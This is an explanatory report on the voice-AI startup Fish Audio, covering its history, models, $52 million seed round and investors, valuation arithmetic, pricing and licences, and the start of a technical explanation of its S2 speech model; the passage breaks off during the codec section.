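# Fish Audio's $52 million seed round and its AI voice models

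## The company, its products and the terms used to describe them

Fish Audio, a startup in Palo Alto, California, announced on 28 July 2026 that it had raised $52 million in seed funding, the term for a young company's first sizeable sale of shares to investors. The company makes AI models that read text aloud and can imitate a particular person's voice from a recording a few seconds long. People use the models on its website, other companies build them into their own products, and anyone can download some of them for free. In the announcement, Fish Audio (2026) said it was one year old and had more than 8 million users. The technology is older than the company, so the age depends on which starting point is used.

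### How the company arose

Shijia Liao, the co-founder and chief scientist, studied at the University of Maryland and then worked at the chip company Nvidia on AI models that interpret video. Liao's projects from that time include LITA, which helps a model find when something happens in a video, according to a conference biography, AI Engineer's *Shijia Liao*. Liao spent free time watching VTubers, streamers who perform through an animated character, and found the synthetic voices lifeless. The company's anniversary essay, Fish Audio's *5 Models, 22 People, 1 Year* (2026), says Liao trained the first speech models in a bedroom on a single RTX 4090, a graphics card that Nvidia sells mainly to gamers.

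In a June 2025 press release, the company, then calling itself Hanabi AI, said Liao had more than seven years of experience in the field. It also said Liao had led or joined several free voice projects that hobbyists had widely adopted, including So-VITS-SVC, GPT-SoVITS and Bert-VITS2.

The bedroom work became Fish Speech, a text-to-speech project that Liao published on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. By July 2026 more than 31,000 GitHub users had starred it, which is roughly the same as bookmarking it. Liao, Wang and colleagues (2024) described the system in *Fish-Speech* in November 2024. They had trained its main part for a week on eight H100s, Nvidia's data-centre chips, and the part that produces the sound for another week on eight 4090s, using about 720,000 hours of recorded speech. The operation was still small by the standards of AI laboratories, but it had far more computing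 power than the single graphics card used at the start.

Rissa Cao, the chief executive, came from the commercial side of voice technology and spent years at Amazon Alexa and Meta. In the anniversary essay, Cao complains that synthetic speech has long been good enough for one sentence but starts to fail by the tenth, because most developers worked on getting the words right and neglected the delivery. In a June 2025 release, Hanabi AI called Liao "founder and CEO" and mentioned a founding team of four. By July 2026, Cao was chief executive and Liao was chief scientist. Jiahua Liu is chief technology officer. The company says it grew from 3 people to 22 over the year.

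### Founding year and legal name

SiliconANGLE's *Fish Audio makes a splash after raising $52M seed funding* (2026) dates the launch to 2023, while the company gives 2025 as its founding year. According to Wikipedia's *Draft:Fish Audio*, the first numbered version of Fish Speech came out on 29 April 2024. The draft is a weak source because editors declined it twice, but if it is right, 2023 most likely refers to Liao's work before that release. A business certainly existed by 18 August 2024, when Fish Audio's *Terms of Use* (2024) took effect, since the terms covered paid services and named a Delaware corporation as the provider.

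The later date is hard to reconcile with the company's own revenue figures. In July 2026 Fish Audio reported that it had gone from zero to $21 million in annual recurring revenue (ARR) in its first year. ARR is current subscription and contract income scaled up to twelve months, not money already earned. But Hanabi AI had claimed annualised revenue of $400,000 for January 2025 and over $5 million for April, both before that first year began. So the year did not start from zero, unless the business of early 2025 counts as a different company. The dates fit together best if the project began in 2023, the paid service in 2024, and the company in its present form, with Cao and Liao as co-founders, in 2025.

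The legal name has also changed, or the company uses more than one. SiliconANGLE reports that the startup is officially Hanabi AI Inc. That name appears in the 2024 terms and in the June 2025 release, where Hanabi AI described Fish Audio as its product arm and OpenAudio as its research lab. But Fish Audio (2025) named "Fish Audio, Inc." as the contracting party in the rules of a marketing programme that took effect on 1 June 2025. Fish Audio (2026) defined its own name as "39 AI, INC. and its Affiliates" in the licence for its S2 model, last updated on 7 March 2026, and required a copyright notice for 39 AI, Inc. on every copy passed on.

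The licence is better evidence of who owns the models than a news report, because it is a legal text by the owner. It is also newer than the terms of use, the June 2025 release and the programme rules. It does not make clear whether Hanabi AI changed its name or became an affiliate, a term that in the licence includes any company under common control. Fish Audio is the trade name in either case.

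### What the company sells

Text-to-speech (TTS) software turns written text into spoken audio. A satnav uses it to announce the next turn, and an author who can't afford a narrator can use it to make an audiobook. TTS is difficult partly because written text leaves out some of the information needed to read it aloud. Turner (2026), in *Fish Audio is taking on voice AI’s most expensive problem*, gives the example of the abbreviation "St.", which a person reads as "Street" or "Saint" without thinking but a model has to work out from the surrounding words.

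Voice cloning means making a model speak in a particular person's voice, using a recording of that person called the reference audio. A video maker who notices a missing sentence while editing can type it and have the model speak it in the right voice instead of recording it. Fish Audio says that five seconds of reference audio are enough and that the process takes about 15 seconds. Users can then publish the cloned voice in the company's public voice library, which Fish Audio says holds more than two million voice models.

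A voice agent is a program that holds a spoken conversation. Someone who rings a dentist to move an appointment may reach one that looks up free times, offers two of them and reads back the choice. Fish Audio lists voice agents among the uses for its models, but it does not sell complete agents. *Fish Audio CEO Rissa Cao on TTS and Enterprise Voice AI* (Stone, 2026) summarises an interview in which Cao said that the company concentrates on the underlying voice models and not on the platform that coordinates a whole call. Other firms supply that platform, and Fish Audio's model provides the voice. The company plans to add a speech-to-speech model, which would take in the caller's speech and answer in speech without a separate text step.

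Customers use the models in two main ways. One is the API, the interface through which a customer's software calls a model on Fish Audio's servers. A delivery firm's computer might send the sentence "Your parcel will arrive between two and three" and receive the audio to play over the phone. The firm has no copy of the model, so it needs a working connection to Fish Audio for every sentence.

The alternative is open weights, meaning that anyone can download the model's parameters, the numbers it learned in training. Fish Audio offers the parameters of S2 Pro on Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. A student can download them to a suitable computer and generate speech there without sending any text to Fish Audio. A shop that wanted to use them for its telephone line would need a separate written licence, because the public one covers only research and non-commercial use. Fish Audio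 calls S2 "open-source", but "open weights" is more accurate because "open-source" normally implies freedom to use software for any purpose, including business.

### The releases in order

The company's main speech models have appeared in this order:

- Fish Speech (2024 to 2025) let a language model work out pronunciation straight from the text. Earlier systems usually relied on phonetic rules for each language and, as Liao and Wang's paper argues, stumbled over words whose sound depends on context.
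- S1 (June 2025) took stage directions. A user could write "(angry)" or "(confident but hiding fear)" into a script, in any of 11 languages.
- S2 (10 March 2026) accepted directions in free wording at any point in a sentence, and could generate a conversation between several speakers in one pass. Its developers, Liao, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Fish Audio S2 Technical Report*, trained it on speech in about 80 languages and dialects.
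- S2.1 Pro (July 2026) brought faster speech from a shorter sample. The Next Web's *Fish Audio gives its voice AI away, and charges for the latency* (2026) puts the delay before the first sound at about 70 milliseconds, and notes that the company held this model back from open release.
- Drama 3 (13 October 2026) was a model for performance. Fish Audio (2026) advertised control over every word and changes of emotion in mid-sentence.
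- S3 Pro (2 December 2026) concentrates on reading names, numbers, dates, codes and addresses correctly during live calls. It covers 68 languages, against the 83 that the company claims for S2.1 Pro.

Sources give different launch dates for S1. Hanabi AI opened it to the public as a free beta, under the name OpenAudio S1, in early June 2025. The *Fish Audio* entry on Product Hunt, a website where companies present new products, lists 20 October 2025, and Fish Audio's own list of updates dates the launch to 9 November. The June date matters for the history of the technology because anyone could use the model from then on; the autumn dates come from later publicity. A smaller version, S1-mini, had open weights.

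The sources agree that S2.1 Pro was released in July. *Fish Audio*, a page on the AI model marketplace OpenRouter, lists that month, and the company announced the model's public launch together with the funding in an X post that the aggregator traeai reproduced.

In *Fish Audio S3 Pro*, Cao (2026) writes that the two autumn models, Drama 3 and S3 Pro, share an architecture and that almost everything new in S3 Pro concerns reading real-world text correctly. The announcement, which Liao and Liu also signed, states, "Drama 3 was built to perform. S3 Pro is built to be right." A misread postcode matters more on a bank's telephone line than in an acted performance.

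Fish Audio now offers more than speech generation. Of the five models it says it shipped in the year to July 2026, one turned speech into text. In December the company was replacing that model with a second generation, Transcribe 2, which includes a version for live audio meant for voice agents. The company's home page also offers lip-sync for avatars, which matches an on-screen figure's mouth to the generated speech.

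### Who uses the models

The company says its first users were game developers, anime fans and people dubbing characters for fun. Individual creators still use the website to make narration for videos and audiobooks. Business customers came later, and Cao told The Next Web that their needs differ. Game studios look for expressive characters, while makers of avatars, the artificial presenters in training and marketing videos, want realism. Companies that build voice agents need replies that start quickly and still sound human, because callers, unlike audiobook listeners, notice delays in generating speech.

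Most of the customers Fish Audio names are software firms that pass its voices on to their own clients. HeyGen makes video avatars, and OpenArt makes images and video with AI. Retell and LiveKit supply tools for building voice agents, Telnyx runs telephone services for businesses, and Sanas sells software that changes the accents of call-centre staff as they speak. A person can therefore hear a Fish Audio voice on a customer service line without having heard of the company.

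Fish Audio is also seeking customers among hospitals, banks and other organisations that handle sensitive data. It offers them installation on their own machines, a promise to keep none of their data, and configurations that comply with HIPAA, the American law on the privacy of health records. Cao told Turner that one of the world's largest banks had warned that wrong pronunciation could cost it millions of dollars a day. Cao did not name the bank, and the only public source for the estimate is Fish Audio, which sells a product meant to prevent such errors.

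## The financing round: amount, investors and comparable deals

Cao told TechCrunch that Fish Audio ran efficiently and needed no outside capital while it offered only an open-source project and subscriptions for creators, according to Sunil (2026) in *Fish Audio raises $50 million in seed funding*. He said the company turned to investors, who were already taking more interest, because it wanted to build more advanced models and serve large companies. Selling to customers such as banks and hospitals requires salespeople and contracts that a hobby project doesn't need. The account gives no profit or loss figures, so it is unclear whether "efficiently" means that the company covered its costs.

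### The amount and the investors

Coreline Ventures and Capital Today led the $52 million round, which normally means they negotiated the terms and invested the most. Fish Audio named seven other investors: 359 Capital, Play Time, HF0, 645 Ventures, Parable, Carya Venture Partners and Alphalist Partners. Some angel investors, who are individuals investing their own money, also took part, but the company did not name them or say how much any investor contributed.

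Part of the money may have arrived well before July. In the anniversary essay, Cao thanks the angels "who put money in when there wasn't much to look at", which suggests they invested before the company had 8 million users. Either the $52 million includes smaller, earlier sums, or Cao was thanking earlier investors who had invested again.

Some reports, including Sunil's article and the TechCrunch story it links to, put the total at $50 million. Nobody involved has publicly explained the difference, but it is most likely due to rounding, because the lead investors, date and revenue figure all match. Sunil's list of investors also differs from the company's by adding Bayhouse Ventures and leaving out 645 Ventures. The company gave the same nine names in its press release and its essay, so its list is safer to rely on, though it may have left out a small investor.

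The dates also vary, though all the sources concern the same round. The essay is dated 27 July, Fish Audio (2026) issued the press release shortly after midday in New York on 28 July, and coverage continued into August.

### What the company plans to do with the money

Fish Audio says it will spend the money on new kinds of model, a sales team for large customers and better tools for developers. It has not said how much will go to each.

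The new models would take the company beyond reading text aloud. One is an audio-understanding model, which could in principle pick up things that a transcript loses, such as the annoyance of a caller who says "fine". According to Sunil, the company intended to release it in 2026. The other is the speech-to-speech model. SiliconANGLE describes it as speech-to-speech translation, but the company's own texts don't mention translation and could equally describe a model that answers a caller in the same language. Fish Audio's two big speech releases of the autumn, Drama 3 and S3 Pro, both still turned text into speech.

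The work on developer tools includes closer integration with the voice-agent platforms LiveKit and Retell. A clinic's software supplier that already uses one of these platforms can then choose a Fish Audio voice without writing the connection itself. The sales team would deal with buyers who want a negotiated contract, such as the banks in the previous section.

Fish Audio's $52 million round is large for a company of 22 people, at about $2.4 million per employee. It is also far more than the early models needed. If an H100 chip rents for $3 an hour, the week on eight H100s that trained the main part of the 2024 system would have cost about $4,000, excluding failed attempts, data and salaries. Fish Audio clearly expects the next models, or the business of selling them, to cost much more.

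### Coreline Ventures

Coreline is a young firm that began as the early-stage investing arm of DCM Ventures, a Silicon Valley investment firm. When DCM Ventures announced the separation, it said that Osuke Honda, a general partner who had spent 17 years there, would lead the new firm. DCM Ventures also expected Coreline's first fund to invest most of its capital in Japan.

Coreline describes itself in Techboard's *Coreline Ventures* as an early-stage investor that makes a small number of investments in the United States, Japan and Korea. It lists companies its founding team has backed, including the Japanese software firms freee and Sansan and the Korean internet company Kakao. The team made several of those investments while at DCM.

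F4 Fund's profile *Coreline Ventures*, compiled by an automated research tool, lists the firm's usual first investment as between $500,000 and $8 million. It also lists two other speech companies in Coreline's portfolio: DubGuild, which develops speech models, and nocall, which sells an AI telephone service to businesses. The profile is less reliable than a statement from the firm, but if the range is roughly right, Coreline either invested far more than usual in Fish Audio or supplied a small part of the $52 million.

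Honda gave two reasons for investing. Honda expects voice to become the default way of using AI, and credits Fish Audio with an "unbeatable track record" in performance, languages, emotional expression and cost. Honda also called the company the default choice for creators, developers and now enterprises, but offered no market-share figures to support the claim and, as a new shareholder, has a financial interest in making it. Honda was more guarded about the voice library when speaking to the press, saying its value depends on whether creators trust the platform, The Next Web reported.

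### Capital Today

Kathy Xu founded Capital Today, a Chinese venture capital firm that made its name with early investments in consumer internet companies. The firm works on a much larger scale than Coreline. According to Startupbusiness' *Kathy Xu, China’s ‘VC queen’, is backing ByteDance*, it keeps each fund between $600 million and $800 million and builds it around four companies that it hopes will become very large. It sets aside up to $120 million for each of the four so that it can buy more shares as the company grows. It held about 40% of the online retailer JD.com and remained an investor for 12 years.

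The firm has since moved heavily into AI. Chen reports in *Top Chinese venture fund dismisses talk of quitting ‘dead’ market* that Capital Today denied rumours that it would stop investing in startups and pointed to its AI deals, including one with Moonshot AI, the Beijing company that makes the Kimi models. Startupbusiness also lists Zhipu AI, another Chinese developer of language models, and says that Capital Today put more money into both companies several times over three years. Capital Today also has a stake in ByteDance, the owner of TikTok.

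If Coreline followed its usual practice and paid no more than $8 million, the other investors supplied at least $44 million, most of it probably from Capital Today, the other lead. Capital Today could also invest more later. Even if it had paid for the entire round, it would have used less than half of what it reserves for a favoured company. Whether it counts Fish Audio as one is not public.

Nobody from Capital Today appears in the press release, so the firm's reasons for investing can only be inferred. Xu has argued that basic AI models may become a commodity, and that companies building on them need proprietary data to defend their position. Fish Audio has such data because it trains its models partly on its users' preferences. The company would fit Xu's view, but so would many other AI companies.

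### The missing valuation

Neither the company nor the two leads disclosed a valuation, the price that the deal put on the whole company. The size of the round does not reveal it, because the price also depends on how large a share the investors received. In the simplest case, where investors pay cash for newly issued shares, the sum is:

value after the round = money invested ÷ share of the company sold

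If the $52 million bought 20% of Fish Audio, the company was worth $260 million after the round, or $520 million if it bought 10%. Subtracting the $52 million gives the value before the round, which is what investors thought the existing business was worth. All the ownership stakes in this table are hypothetical.

| Share sold (assumed) | Value before the round | Value after the round | Value after the round ÷ ARR |
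|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | $468 million | $520 million | 24.8 |
| 15% | $295 million | $347 million | 16.5 |
| 20% | $208 million | $260 million | 12.4 |
| 25% | $156 million | $208 million | 9.9 |

The difference matters most to existing shareholders. The company would raise $52 million either way, but a founder who owned 40% before the round would own 36% if the company sold a 10% stake and 30% if it sold 25%.

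The last column is a valuation multiple, the value of the whole company divided by its revenue, which investors use to compare the prices of companies with different incomes. Dividing the $52 million Fish Audio raised by its $21 million of ARR gives about 2.5, meaning the round brought in about two and a half years of income at the July rate. This figure is not a valuation multiple, because $52 million is the amount invested. If the whole company had been worth $52 million after the round, the new investors would own all of it.

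### Whether "seed" is the right word

A seed round has no fixed definition, and companies choose the label themselves. Seed money usually pays for building a product and finding out whether anyone wants it, and the next round, the Series A, pays for selling it more widely. Fish Audio already had millions of users and $21 million in annual recurring revenue, and it wanted the money partly for a sales team. By that standard, the July round looks more like a Series A. The Next Web described it as a round that the company "still calls a seed".

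The amount is also unusual. *Venture Capital & Startup Funding Roundup, July 28, 2026* (ChinaTechNews.com, 2026) cites figures from the data company Crunchbase showing that startups in AI security, a neighbouring field, had raised $855 million in more than 150 seed rounds since January. The average was therefore at most $5.7 million, and Fish Audio raised about nine times as much. An average from another field is a rough yardstick, but Coreline usually invests up to $8 million, which also suggests that $52 million is large for a seed round.

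Fish Audio's round can be called a seed round because it was probably the first time the company sold a large block of shares to professional investors. The company dates its start to 2025, and no earlier round of comparable size is publicly known. Other audio companies use the word "seed" loosely too. Fortune (2025) reported in October that AudioShake, whose software prepares recordings for film and music editors among others, had more than 40 business customers when it raised a $14 million seed round. Jessica Powell had been its chief executive for about four years by then.

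The "seed" label therefore marks where the July deal comes in the company's history but is a poor guide to how far the business has developed. Revenue and the amount raised are better measures for comparing Fish Audio with other startups.

### How the round compares with those of other voice companies

The closest match in both label and size is the $70 million seed round raised by Gradium, which grew out of Kyutai, a nonprofit AI research lab. SiliconANGLE's *Audio language model startup Gradium raises $70M* (2025) reports that the company launched on 2 December 2025, three months after its founding. FirstMark Capital and Eurazeo led the round, and former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt was among the individual investors. Gradium said it already had paying customers, but the article gives no revenue figure.

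| Company | Reported | Amount | Type of financing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cartesia | March 2025 | $64 million | Series A |
| AudioShake | October 2025 | $14 million | Seed |
| Gradium | December 2025 | $70 million | Seed |
| Boson AI | July 2026 | $70 million | Total raised in three years |
| ElevenLabs | July 2026 (as a recent deal) | $500 million | Round at an $11 billion valuation |
| Fish Audio | July 2026 | $52 million | Seed |

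Gradium raised $18 million more than Fish Audio, although its business was much less developed. Its investors were paying mainly for a team with experience at Google DeepMind and Meta. Fish Audio's investors could examine a year of sales, which should have made their decision less risky, although the figures come from the company. Neither valuation is known, so we can't tell which group got the better price.

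The Cartesia figure, from a headline in Fortune (2025), is the oldest in the table, and the company may have raised more since. The figure is useful mainly for showing that a round's label is not a reliable guide to its size, since Cartesia's Series A was smaller than Gradium's seed round and only $12 million larger than Fish Audio's.

ElevenLabs, the best-known specialist in synthetic voices, raised $500 million, nearly ten times as much as Fish Audio, at an $11 billion valuation. If that valuation includes the new money, the investors received only about 4.5% of the company. Fish Audio would need a valuation of more than $1.1 billion to raise $52 million for the same share, so the size of a round is a poor guide to a company's valuation.

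SiliconANGLE reported an $11 billion valuation for ElevenLabs, and a day later The Next Web put it at around $22 billion. The $11 billion figure is more reliable because it comes from a specific deal. The Next Web did not say where its figure came from, and it could reflect a later sale of shares or an offer under negotiation.

Boson AI may be a better guide to the competition Fish Audio is about to face. The Californian startup was preparing its first speech-to-speech model in July 2026 and, according to *How an ex-AWS scientist plans to take on OpenAI and Meta* (Herrera, 2026), had raised $70 million in total. Like Fish Audio, it seeks banks and healthcare companies as customers, lets customers run the system on their own machines and promises lower prices than its rivals. OpenAI, Microsoft and Meta had also recently released new voice models. In text-to-speech, Fish Audio had a popular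 free project and many users before it raised any large sum. It has no comparable head start in speech-to-speech, where it has $52 million to compete with companies that have far bigger budgets.

No later financing of Fish Audio was publicly known by early December 2026. F4 Fund's profile of Coreline, last updated on 29 October, lists three further investments by Coreline in August and September, all in other companies.

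## How the company earns money from models it gives away

Fish Audio gives away the weights of some of its models for noncommercial use. It also offers free API access to its newest model, without guarantees. It earns money when users need more than these free options provide. For example, a hobbyist who starts selling videos needs commercial rights, and a hospital that can't let patient data leave the building needs its own installation.

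| Way of using the models | Price in the second half of 2026 | Main conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Download of S2 Pro | Free | Research, hobby use and testing only |
| Free API | Free | No guaranteed speed or uptime |
| Creator subscription | $15, $100 or $999 a month | Commercial rights and a monthly allowance |
| Paid API | $15 per million bytes of text for most models | Cost rises with use |
| Enterprise contract | From $999 a month | Guarantees and data-handling terms available |
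| Self-hosting | From $10,000 for setup plus $10,000 a month | Twelve-month commitment |

### The licence on the downloadable models

Under the S2 licence, non-commercial users may change the model and pass it on. Fish Audio counts evaluation and testing as non-commercial, so a company can try S2 Pro on its own computers before deciding whether to pay. But it can't use the model to read training manuals to its staff without paying, because the licence treats a business's internal operations as commercial.

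Users own the audio they generate, but they may not use it to create or improve another company's general-purpose generative model. Anyone who distributes S2 or offers a product that contains it must display "Built with Fish Audio", which gives the company some free advertising.

A business needs Fish Audio's permission to build S2 into a product, even if it runs the model on its own machines. The company's page for developers, *Production-grade voice AI. Priced like a startup. Open like a community*, correctly describes the arrangement as "Open weights. Paid commercial license." For businesses, the permission requirement contradicts Fish Audio's product page for S2, copied on another website, which called the code and weights "fully open-source" and promised integration "without vendor lock-in".

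The restriction goes back to the first release in 2024. On the download page, Fish Audio's *Fish Speech V1*, people had to tick a box agreeing to non-commercial use only before downloading the model.

The ban on commercial use led to an argument on Hugging Face late that year. In a post titled *That is not free software, as you forbid commercial use*, JLouisBiz described skipping Fish Speech because of its non-commercial tag and installing Mozilla's speech software instead. The critic guessed that a thousand other people had done the same, and added that Fish Audio could not enforce the ban abroad. A member of the Fish Audio team replied that "vultures" would profit as soon as the restriction was lifted. The team member wrote that the creators of So-VITS-SVC and Bert-VITS2, two earlier free projects that Liao had worked on, had not earned "a single penny", while Fish Speech had cost nearly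 a million dollars. The team also threatened to pause its open releases, but it later released S1-mini and S2.

The licence also protects the company's hosted service. Without it, any cloud firm could run S2 Pro for paying customers and undercut Fish Audio, because it would have no research to pay for. The model's Hugging Face page listed no outside company hosting S2 Pro, although 46 users had asked for one. The marketplace OpenRouter sells access to the model, but at Fish Audio's own rate of $15 per million bytes.

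### Free access to the newest model

Fish Audio kept the weights of S2.1 Pro private and offered free API access instead. Fish Audio (2026) announced the offer on 23 June, about a month before it publicised the model's launch together with the funding. The offer was due to end on 24 July, but the company extended it to the end of July and later to 31 August.

Developers using the free service got the same model as paying customers, with no fixed cap on how much speech they could generate. Fish Audio put ElevenLabs' free allowance at six to ten minutes a month. In return, developers accepted that the service might be slow or unavailable and that Fish Audio might use their requests to improve the model. Fish Audio asked any business with more than $1 million in annual recurring revenue to get in touch before using the free service. The company says the lower cost of running the model made the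 offer affordable.

To switch to the paid version, a developer only has to change the model's name in the request from "s2.1-pro-free" to "s2.1-pro". By the time a product has enough callers to need guarantees, its developer has already built it around Fish Audio's voices.

Fish Audio gave conflicting information about whether people could sell what they made on the free plan. Chen, in *Fish Audio Raises $52M to Build AI Voice Models*, found that the pricing page listed "commercial use" among the free plan's features, while the company's terms limited non-paying users to personal, non-commercial use. The 2024 terms explicitly grant commercial rights to users of paid services. A video maker who earns money from advertising is therefore safer with a paid plan.

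### What paying customers get

In August, the monthly plans for creators cost $15 (Plus), $100 (Pro) and $999 (Max), according to CostBench (2026), a site that tracks software prices. During the summer promotion, Plus cost $5.50 a month for people who paid for a year.

The Plus plan includes about 200 minutes of speech a month. Subscribers who pay full price and use the whole allowance pay $4.50 an hour, while the API costs about $1.25 an hour by the company's estimate. For the extra money, they get a website they can use without writing code and storage for private cloned voices.

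Enterprise contracts start at $999 a month, according to Fish Audio's *Voice infrastructure for enterprises*. The company guarantees "up to 99%" uptime on its premium tier. Even 99% would allow more than seven hours of downtime in a 30-day month. Many cloud services promise 99.9%, which allows about 43 minutes, so a bank would probably want better terms for its telephone line.

Fish Audio normally stores customers' data in the United States, but under an enterprise contract it can agree never to write their text or audio to disk. It will also sign the agreement that American health providers need before they share patients' data with a supplier. An outside audit of its security controls was still under way when the company published these terms.

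Customers with stricter needs can run the models themselves. Fish Audio supplies a software package that runs in a customer's own data centre, even on a network with no internet connection. Each installation has its own licence. The first year costs at least $130,000, including the setup fee.

Self-hosting is therefore a poor way for most businesses to save money. The $10,000 monthly fee would buy about 670 million bytes of text through the API, and a self-hosting customer also has to pay for hardware. Fish Audio's *Cheapest Text to Speech API for Developers in 2026* put the break-even point at around 50 million characters a month, but that much English text costs only $750 through the API. The estimate works if the customer pays only for computing, but a business also has to pay for the licence.

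### What a million characters cost

Fish Audio charges by the byte, a unit of computer storage. In UTF-8, the standard way of storing text, an English letter, space or comma takes up one byte and a Chinese character usually takes up three:

- 1 million English characters × 1 byte = 1 million bytes, which cost $15.
- 1 million Chinese characters × 3 bytes = 3 million bytes, which cost $45.

A 90,000-word novel in English comes to about half a million bytes, or $7.50. A 200-character appointment reminder costs 0.3 cents.

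CostBench warns that this pricing method triples costs for Chinese, Japanese and Korean. That is true per character but misleading per hour of speech, at least for Chinese, where each character is a whole syllable. At 250 characters a minute, a million Chinese characters last about 67 hours and cost 67 cents an hour. A million English characters, or about 180,000 words, last 20 hours at an audiobook pace of 150 words a minute and cost 75 cents an hour. Fish Audio estimates 12 hours for the English text, which implies 250 words a minute, faster than most narrators read.

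Fish Audio's billing by the byte matters more in a comparison with rivals that charge by the character. Le Fil IA's *Meilleures API de clonage vocal en 2026* (2026), an automated French summary of a price survey, gives the survey's rates for Inworld and ElevenLabs, which were checked on 20 September. Chen gives the price of ElevenLabs' cheaper Flash model. Google Cloud's *Text-to-Speech pricing* lists the price of its Neural2 voices.

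| Model | 1 million English characters | 1 million Chinese characters |
|---|---|---|
| Inworld, lowest rate in the survey | $12.50 | $12.50 |
| Fish Audio S3 Pro | $15 | $45 |
| Google Neural2 | $16 | $16 |
| ElevenLabs Flash | $50 | $50 |
| Fish Audio Drama 3, without discount | $50 | $150 |
| ElevenLabs v3 | $100 | $100 |

Fish Audio's price advantage is mainly over ElevenLabs. S3 Pro costs less than a sixth as much as ElevenLabs v3 in English and less than half as much in Chinese. Inworld is slightly cheaper than Fish Audio in English and much cheaper in Chinese. The Chinese figures for Inworld and ElevenLabs assume that both companies count every character once, as Google does.

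Large customers often pay less than the public rates. Fish Audio concedes in *Best Text to Speech API for High-Volume Usage* that big, predictable users can negotiate prices well below list with Google and Microsoft.

### Revenue and users

Fish Audio reports annual recurring revenue of over $5 million for April 2025 and $21 million for July 2026. A figure of about $10 million for February 2026 is less well documented, but if it is right, revenue roughly doubled in the next five months. ElevenLabs ended 2025 with more than $330 million, according to *ElevenLabs rockets to $330 million in annual revenue* (Gülen, 2026). That is nearly 16 times Fish Audio's figure for July 2026.

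Developers and enterprises account for two-thirds of Fish Audio's revenue, or about $14 million a year at the July rate. The other $7 million presumably comes mostly from creators. If all of it came from Plus subscriptions at $15 a month, Fish Audio would have about 39,000 subscribers, or 0.5% of its eight million users. At the promotional price of $5.50, it would have about 106,000. The actual number of subscribers could be lower than either estimate because some creators buy more expensive plans.

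The eight million users include people who use the open-weight releases as well as the hosted service, The Next Web reported, so not all of them are customers or even account holders. Fish Audio's anniversary essay nevertheless described them all as being "on the platform". The company can count accounts but can only estimate how many people run a downloaded model. Hugging Face recorded 436,381 downloads of S2 Pro in one month, but a single developer's servers can account for many of those.

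Fish Audio does not disclose how many users pay, how much of its income comes from its largest customers, or whether it makes a profit. The share from its largest customers matters because many of the customers it names resell its voices to their own clients. If one of these platforms provided a fifth of the revenue, losing it would cost Fish Audio more than $4 million a year.

In July, the company had 22 employees and about $950,000 of annual recurring revenue per employee. That would easily cover ordinary salaries, but the cost of computing is unknown, and every free request adds to it.

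### What changed after August

Fish Audio still offered free access in early December, three months after the August deadline. According to its *Pricing and rate limits*, developers can use S3 Pro for free for testing, prototyping and development. The free version lacks the setting that reduces delay, which makes it less suitable for live calls. A startup can build a voice agent with it but will probably want to pay before using the agent for calls with real customers.

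S3 Pro kept the standard API price of $15 per million bytes, the same as the models in Fish Audio's *API Pricing* from November 2025. Drama 3 launched at $10, which the company describes as 80% off, so its full price is $50. Fish Audio extended the discount from 30 November to 14 December, so in early December nobody had yet had to pay the full price.

Transcribe 2 Pro, the company's new speech-to-text model, will cost $0.16 per hour of audio from January, down from $0.36 for its first transcription model.

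Fish Audio also changed how customers buy capacity. It limits how many requests each customer can run at once, so a firm that generates speech for 40 simultaneous calls needs a limit of at least 40. An earlier version of Fish Audio's *Pricing and rate limits* shows that in mid-November customers could raise the limit by prepaying for credit. By early December they had to move to a higher monthly plan to raise it. This may make income steadier, and it could raise annual recurring revenue without any increase in use, because a monthly plan counts as recurring income more clearly than an occasional payment.

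It is hard to tell which customers arrived after the free period. In October, Fish Audio's home page listed customers including Runware, which supplies AI models to developers, and the Japanese character company Pictoria. But Runware already offered S2.1 Pro in June, and Fish Audio doesn't say when the others became customers. In early December, the latest public revenue figure was still the $21 million from July.

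### Whether the free models pay for themselves

The argument for giving models away is that developers choose tools by trying them. A programmer can test S2 Pro without asking a manager for money, and may recommend Fish Audio later when the employer needs a voice for its product. Free users also send the company text in languages and accents its staff would not have thought to test. Revenue roughly quadrupled between April 2025 and July 2026, while Fish Audio released S1-mini and S2 for download, but the paid models also improved over that period, so the growth could have come from them.

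In the anniversary essay, Cao wrote that giving S2.1 Pro away had become "a successful strategy". The free offer was only five weeks old, so it was too early to know how many developers would pay once they needed guarantees. A better test would be the share of free API users who had become paying customers a few months later, but Fish Audio has not published that figure.

Users who ignore the licence probably cost the company little. A small firm that secretly generates ten million English characters a month avoids an API bill of $150. A bank has far more to lose from running unlicensed software and wants the support and guarantees that come with a contract.

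Rivals are a bigger threat, because customers can change suppliers easily. Fish Audio tells users of ElevenLabs, Cartesia and Rime that most of them can switch in under a week. Its own customers can presumably leave just as fast, and a firm that buys Fish Audio's voices through a platform such as Retell may only have to change a setting.

The company has protected its income by not offering models newer than S2 for download. That gives businesses a reason to pay for the hosted service, but the free download becomes less attractive as S2 ages. If a competitor releases a better model that businesses can use for free, developers will have less reason to start with Fish Audio.

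## How the model turns text and a short recording into speech

S2 is the easiest Fish Audio model to explain, because the company published a detailed technical report on it in March 2026. It works much like the language model in a chatbot, except that it repeatedly predicts the next slice of sound instead of the next piece of text.

Fish Audio has published much less about its newer hosted models, except for Drama 3. It says only that S2.1 Pro improves on S2 in quality, delay and capacity, and takes directions the same way. Cao reports that S3 Pro, which shares Drama 3's architecture, reads names and numbers better, but does not explain what changed. The company has also kept private the workings of Live 3, a November model for voice agents that can listen while it speaks. Han, Li, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Fish Audio Drama 3 Technical Report*, describe Drama 3's design and announce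 the release of its weights on GitHub and Hugging Face, so S2 is no longer the newest Fish Audio model that people can download.

### The three stages

Suppose an author wants to hear "The train leaves at seven" in their own voice and supplies a ten-second recording. SGLang's *FishAudio S2 Pro*, a guide to running the model with the open-source server program SGLang, divides the work into three stages:

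1. A preparation step converts the text and the reference audio into tokens and arranges them in a prompt. A token is a number that stands for a piece of text or part of a slice of sound.
2. The generator produces new audio tokens, one slice of sound after another, until it produces a token that means "end".
3. The codec turns the new audio tokens into sound.

Before the first stage, Fish Audio's hosted service uses rules for each language to spell out numbers, dates, units and symbols, so a price such as "$1,249.50" reaches the model as words. The service detects the language automatically, but customers have been able to specify it since October. They can also add a pronunciation dictionary, for example to replace "km/h" with "kilometres per hour" or to give a surname in phonetic symbols.

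The language model works out how to pronounce ordinary words, as it did in Fish Speech. The rules for numbers and symbols suggest that the model was not reliable enough on its own for text such as prices and dates.

### The codec

Digital sound is a long list of measurements, called samples. S2 works with 44,100 samples a second, the same rate as a CD. If a language model had to predict every sample separately, ten seconds of speech would take 441,000 steps. The codec first groups the samples into frames:

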